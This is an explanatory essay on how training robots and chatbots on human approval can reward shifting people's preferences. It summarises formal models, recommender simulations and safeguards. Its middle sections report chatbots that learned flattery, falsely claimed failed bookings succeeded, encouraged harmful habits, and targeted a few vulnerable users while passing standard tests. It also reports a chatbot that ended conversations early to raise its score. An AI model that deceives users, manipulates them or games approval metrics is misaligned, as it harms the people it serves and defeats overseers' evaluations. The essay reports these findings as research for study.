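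Some parts of the experiment make adaptation hard to detect. The elbow conditions always ran in order from no prior exercise to the most, so tiredness and practice increased together. When a person's answers contradicted each other, the researchers had them answer again until the conflict was gone, and analysed only the final answers. This removes mistakes but may also remove signs that the person's standard was shifting.

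In the elbow experiment, people tried the same setting at the beginning and end of each condition. This balanced the comparisons between settings, and it could also help separate a correct reward from human adaptation. If someone called the setting unacceptable at first and acceptable 25 trials later, the change must have come from the person or the circumstances.

### Rating the teaching instead of the result

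Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, studied how people experience teaching a robot. Fourteen people taught a robot arm how to hand them objects and taught a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They did this by ranking three movements at a time. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which movements to show:

- One method chose the movements whose ranking would tell it most about the person's preferences.
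- Another searched for movements that the person would rank higher and higher.
- The new method, CMA-ES-IG, searched for better movements but also kept them different enough for people to tell apart.

People rated how much the robot seemed to adapt to them and how easy it was to teach. They then ranked the three methods and put CMA-ES-IG first. It averaged 5.18 for perceived adaptation on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.48 for the method designed to gain the most information.

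That second method came last in people's rankings, although it may have learned their preferences slightly better than CMA-ES-IG did. It was slightly more accurate in simulations of four other tasks, each with four features like the handover task. But it often showed people movements that it had scored equally, so that their answer would break the tie. Even when its estimate was nearly right, the movements on screen could be poor, and people saw little sign of progress.

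Accuracy and approval may therefore diverge, although the accuracy figures come from simulated people and the approval ratings from real ones. The ratings are good evidence of which method people prefer for teaching a robot, but they don't show whether people would still want the final handover after weeks of practice.

Exposure was also brief. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, reports that people rated each method after five minutes, with the methods in counterbalanced order.

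A later test of endorsement would have to account for what people saw while teaching. A method that keeps improving its suggestions shows people more and more movements close to the one it finally learns, so they already know that movement well when they rate it. The researcher could show a second person the same sequence without letting them rank anything, then have both people rate the result.

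### Telling people what to want

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the features in a robot's reward. Participants corrected a simulated robot arm by typing instructions such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX can add a missing feature, broaden one from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that doesn't matter.

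The researchers gave the 12 participants a goal, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them a movement that met it. Each person used three systems in a counterbalanced order, with five rounds of corrections for each. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than a system that could only add features on task performance, understanding of their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Its one significant advantage in ratings over a system that could only remove features was in understanding their intent (p = 0.031).

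Participants could see the movement the robot was supposed to make, so their ratings are reasonable evidence that FLEX recovered the goal, but not that anyone would want a robot to move that way at home. *CRED* has a similar limit because it also told people what to prefer. Its participants reported lower mental workload than with two other ways of choosing questions, but a person can find it easy to teach a robot something they don't care about.

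Assigned goals could still be useful for measuring adaptation. A researcher could give the robot a reward that conflicts with the assigned goal, such as one that makes it carry coffee straight over the laptop, and ask people every week how well the robot meets that goal. Neither the goal nor the robot would change, so if ratings rose, people must have started judging the same behaviour differently. They might get used to the mistake faster than they would at home, though, especially if the laptop isn't theirs.

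## Can a system that optimises for approval gain by changing people's preferences?

So far, Ana's robot has gained nothing from her getting used to the low shelf, because it followed a reward inferred from her demonstrations, whatever she thought of the result. Suppose the manufacturer trains the robot to maximise her weekly rating. The robot can then earn a better rating by doing what Ana wants or by changing what she wants, and the training rewards both equally.

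Adaptation makes approval hard for a researcher to interpret, and it also gives a robot trained on approval a way to score higher. This can happen without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common and Ana's changing tastes help determine the score.

### Ten weeks with two shelves

Suppose Ana rates the robot out of ten each week. If it uses the high shelf, as she wants, she gives it 6 every week, or 60 points over ten weeks. If it uses the low shelf, she gives it 2 a week for the first two weeks. By the third week she has come to prefer the low shelf, and she gives the robot 9 for each of the remaining eight. The total is 76 points, so a robot that maximises her total rating will use the low shelf.

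Ana's ratings of 9 are sincere. But if she had judged all ten weeks on the low shelf by her first-week preferences, she would have given each a 2, or 20 points in total.

The better choice also depends on how many weeks the training counts. Over four weeks, the high shelf earns 24 points and the low shelf 22. Over five weeks, the high shelf earns 30 and the low shelf 31, so the system scores higher by changing Ana's preferences.

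### A model with more than one version of the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal model for cases like this. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of reward parameters, Θ. Each θ in this set stands for a version of the person, with a reward function R_θ. An action can change the person as well as the world:

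T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in condition θ, leads to state s′ and condition θ′. The value of that step to any version of the person is R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is now the condition of the version judging it. That version doesn't have to be the one who lived through the step, so Ana as she was in the first week can score the tenth.

In this model, θ covers anything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs and moods, so a change in θ is not always a change in preference.

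In the paper's main example, an AI system can leave a man called Bob alone, which earns 10 points a step, or show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first theory, which loses the system 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100 points. Over three steps, influencing Bob earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best according to both versions of Bob.

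They then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the sofa, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would be less troubled by Diana's case. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, we can't tell from the mathematics alone which kind of influence is acceptable.

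### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give an AI system. Applying them to Ana requires a few more made-up numbers. Suppose that once she prefers the low shelf, she would rate the high shelf 3. Whichever shelf she prefers, she would give 5 to a week with the robot switched off, when she puts the mugs away herself. Without the robot, her preferences would stay the same.

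| Objective | Who judges | High shelf | Low shelf | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is each week | 60 | 76 | Uses the low shelf |
| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | 60 | 90 | Uses the low shelf |
| Myopic reward | Ana as she is now, one week at a time | 6 | 2 | Uses the high shelf |
| Initial reward | Ana as she was at the start | 60 | 20 | Uses the high shelf |
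| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have been without the robot | 60 | 20 | Uses the high shelf |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana each week, but the robot may not change her | 60 | Not allowed | Uses the high shelf |
| Privileged reward | A version the designer chooses | 60 or 30 | 20 or 90 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Ana | Rejected | Rejected | Stays off |

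Real-time and final reward are the most permissive of changes to people's preferences. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time nearly use real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Final reward is even more permissive, because the early ratings of 2 no longer count against the robot.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person wants neither before nor after it happens. In one of the paper's examples, the person rates being left alone above being influenced, by 5 points to 0 before the AI influences them and by 25 to 20 after. The AI still gets more reward by influencing them, because the influenced person gives everything a higher score. Ana's robot could gain in the same way by making her rate more generously, without changing her mind about the shelves.

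A myopic robot optimises only the immediate result, so it won't choose a strategy that brings two bad weeks followed by eight good ones. But some ways of influencing people increase its reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommender less later, and a myopic system doesn't take that later loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also show that a system can be less myopic than it seems. If it picks each video by predicting how long the whole session will last, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, its behaviour can gradually approach that of a system that plans ahead.

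A robot that optimises Ana's initial reward gains nothing from ratings she gives after her preferences have changed, but it also ignores any good reasons she may later have for changing her mind. Optimising the initial reward can also lead a system to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will turn him into an unhappy poet and keep encouraging him to write.

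A thought experiment based on the cooking game *Overcooked* shows how a robot could go wrong when optimising either real-time or initial reward. A person can carry onions or plates, and comes to prefer whichever job they do. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves carrying onions can collect more reward. With real-time reward, a robot could block the plates until a person who prefers carrying plates gives up and carries onions. With initial reward, it could keep the same person away from the onions so that they never learn to enjoy carrying them. Carroll and colleagues describe these behaviours as consequences of the objectives and did not test them with people.

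Natural shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but an AI optimising it would still make Derek a poet. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change that would not have happened anyway, including the influence people may want from a teacher or therapist, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves the AI doing nothing. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right version of the person, but choosing that version is the original problem.

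ParetoUD is the most cautious. It accepts a course of action only if every version of the person that could exist likes it at least as much as having no AI. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Ana's robot can't use the low shelf, because the earlier Ana would rate it 2 and prefers an option she rates 5. It can't use the high shelf either, because the later Ana would rate it 3, and her rating counts even though she will never exist if the robot uses that shelf.

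ParetoUD does allow influence when every version of the person agrees. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to expose weaknesses. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a kitchen.

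### Recommenders that shift people's tastes

In an earlier study, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated people whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. The researchers made people with some tastes more predictable than others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving everyone towards those tastes. They then judged each recommender's choices in three ways:

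| Recommender | By people's tastes at the time | By their initial tastes | By the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement but scored worst when judged by people's initial tastes, the same pattern as in Ana's ten weeks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, and that real people may change in more complicated ways.

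In studies with simulated users, the result can also come from how those users were designed. In *SimUSER* (2025), simulated users who saw only action and horror films came to rate those genres more highly, but these users were language models prompted to imitate people.

A change in what real people watch doesn't necessarily mean that their tastes have changed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform that reminded people to sleep. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. According to the researchers, the campaign revealed that people already wanted the promoted content, which the recommender hadn't detected, and the recommender then adjusted what it showed them.

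### Language models trained on thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on approval. They started with a small language model that already had safety training. They used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies, then repeatedly retrained it to give more replies like those that were rated highly.

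What it learned depended on the setting:

- When users asked political questions, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.
- When a booking failed, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error.
- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, it encouraged them.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

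The first two, flattery and deception, don't require changing what anyone wants. In the third, users had the desire before the conversation began. The last comes closest to preference change, but it changed people's decisions, and the researchers had arranged for the users who went ahead to enjoy the experience, an arrangement they describe as unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so the chatbot had little chance to change anyone's tastes gradually.

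The most worrying result came from a version in which only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in the background information it had about them. It gave them bad advice and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model. If a household robot behaved this way, average ratings across thousands of homes could look excellent while a few owners came to harm.

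No real users took part, but real feedback has also pushed chatbots in unwanted directions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal limiting flattery. The Decoder reports that several other changes contributed, and that OpenAI released the update because test results were positive, although some experts had raised concerns.

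OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* proposed, among other remedies, giving much more weight to people's long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, just as looking further ahead helps with clickbait. But a longer view can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Ana's robot had no incentive to change her until its training took at least the next five weeks into account.

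*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a controlled test of a chatbot trained to attract "Love Reactions" from users. Three versions each answered at least a million real prompts. The chatbot received more of these reactions when its training gave them more weight, but the most heavily optimised version also started ending conversations unnecessarily, which improved its score but had little to do with being useful.

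Evidence from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were also above average where people's beliefs seemed to have become distorted, but well below average where their value judgements or actions seemed to have been. Approval may therefore reward the early stages of some harmful influence and punish the results. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

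### Do real people come to want something different?

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They chose straight after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the shift lasts. Some people may also have simply discovered that the AI was easier to talk to than they had expected.

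*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with them. Over four weeks, how much people wanted to keep using the AI diverged from how much they liked it. They still showed signs of wanting to use it, but the month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. An AI trained to maximise continued use could therefore have scored well without making anyone's life better.

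In those trials, the researchers set the AI's behaviour, so the results don't show that training on approval would have produced it. The GPT-4o and Love Reaction cases involved training on real approval, but they show a change in the chatbot's behaviour, not in what people valued. The simulations connect training on approval to changed preferences, but only for simulated people. A system trained on approval could plausibly change real people's preferences and gain approval by doing so, but none of these studies demonstrates that full sequence.

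### Robots that guide people openly

The robots that got people to turn a table the other way were also built to influence their partners. But their designers had chosen the goal in advance, and once the table was through the door, influencing the person further would not have increased the robot's reward.

A robot trained only on approval has no such stopping point, because any change in Ana that raises her rating from a 6 to a 9 increases its reward.

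The influence in the table task was also easy to notice. People saw the robot push the other way, and one version told them which way to turn. They could have objected to either, whereas the simulated users whose bookings failed couldn't have known that the chatbot had lied. But openness alone isn't enough, because the bottle-clearing robot pushed just as visibly for a goal that the researchers had chosen only because the person hadn't chosen it.

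The table case is also easier to justify because people were mistaken about what the robot's sensor could see. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could judge each outcome by what the person would think of it if their beliefs were correct. A robot judged this way may correct someone's mistake about a sensor but gains nothing by deceiving them. That standard doesn't help with Ana's case, because she has no false beliefs about her shelves.

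### Safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is a penalty for shifting preferences. The 2022 recommender study rewarded engagement as judged by people's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. In Ana's case, the robot could add a fraction w of the score that her initial preferences would give. The high shelf would then score 60 + 60w and the low shelf 76 + 20w. The high shelf scores higher only if w is above 0.4, so a penalty that is too small leaves the robot with an incentive to shift her preferences.

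In the recommender simulation, the penalty cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slight, though a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The penalty also requires predicting how people's preferences will change. The model the researchers trained to do this ranked the recommenders correctly. But it gave one harmful recommender a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, so a designer who relied on that figure would have underestimated the damage.

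*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on the total change a system may cause and the speed of that change. The acceptable amount depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, the right comparison might be a human tutor's influence. But a limit on size applies to good and bad changes alike, so it could stop a robot from helping someone overcome a strong fear of using the stairs while allowing a small push towards an unhealthy habit.

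Judging a system by people's earlier preferences protects them from changes it might cause, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that a system judged this way will fit people less and less well as their values change. The manufacturer could compromise by asking people again at intervals, but if Ana has already come to prefer the low shelf by then, her new answer will lock in the change that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

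Consent avoids some of these problems. The robot could ask Ana on the first evening whether she would like to try the low shelf for two weeks, and return to the high shelf afterwards unless she says otherwise. She would then know about the influence and could compare both shelves. Consent is less helpful when a person's wishes conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. The assistant can't follow her earlier instruction without overruling her current request. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people state directly how they feel about being changed, which the DR-MDP can express only indirectly.

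People can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. The strategy works in the model partly because opinions return to where they started once the influence weakens. It also requires people to notice the influence, and Ana may not notice that she has stopped minding.

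Williams and colleagues tried to filter out bad behaviour during training, with limited success. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It also improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling.

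Ratings from outsiders are harder to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to each one's weaknesses. Outsiders who watched recordings of Ana's kitchen wouldn't have got used to the low shelf, but they also wouldn't know where she likes her mugs, and a robot that hid its mistakes could still fool them.

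The simplest option for a household robot may be not to train it on the owner's approval at all. The robot could keep the reward it inferred from Ana's demonstrations, plan one evening at a time, and change shelves only when she asks. It might still be wrong about the mugs, and she might still get used to the mistake, but her adapting would not increase its reward.
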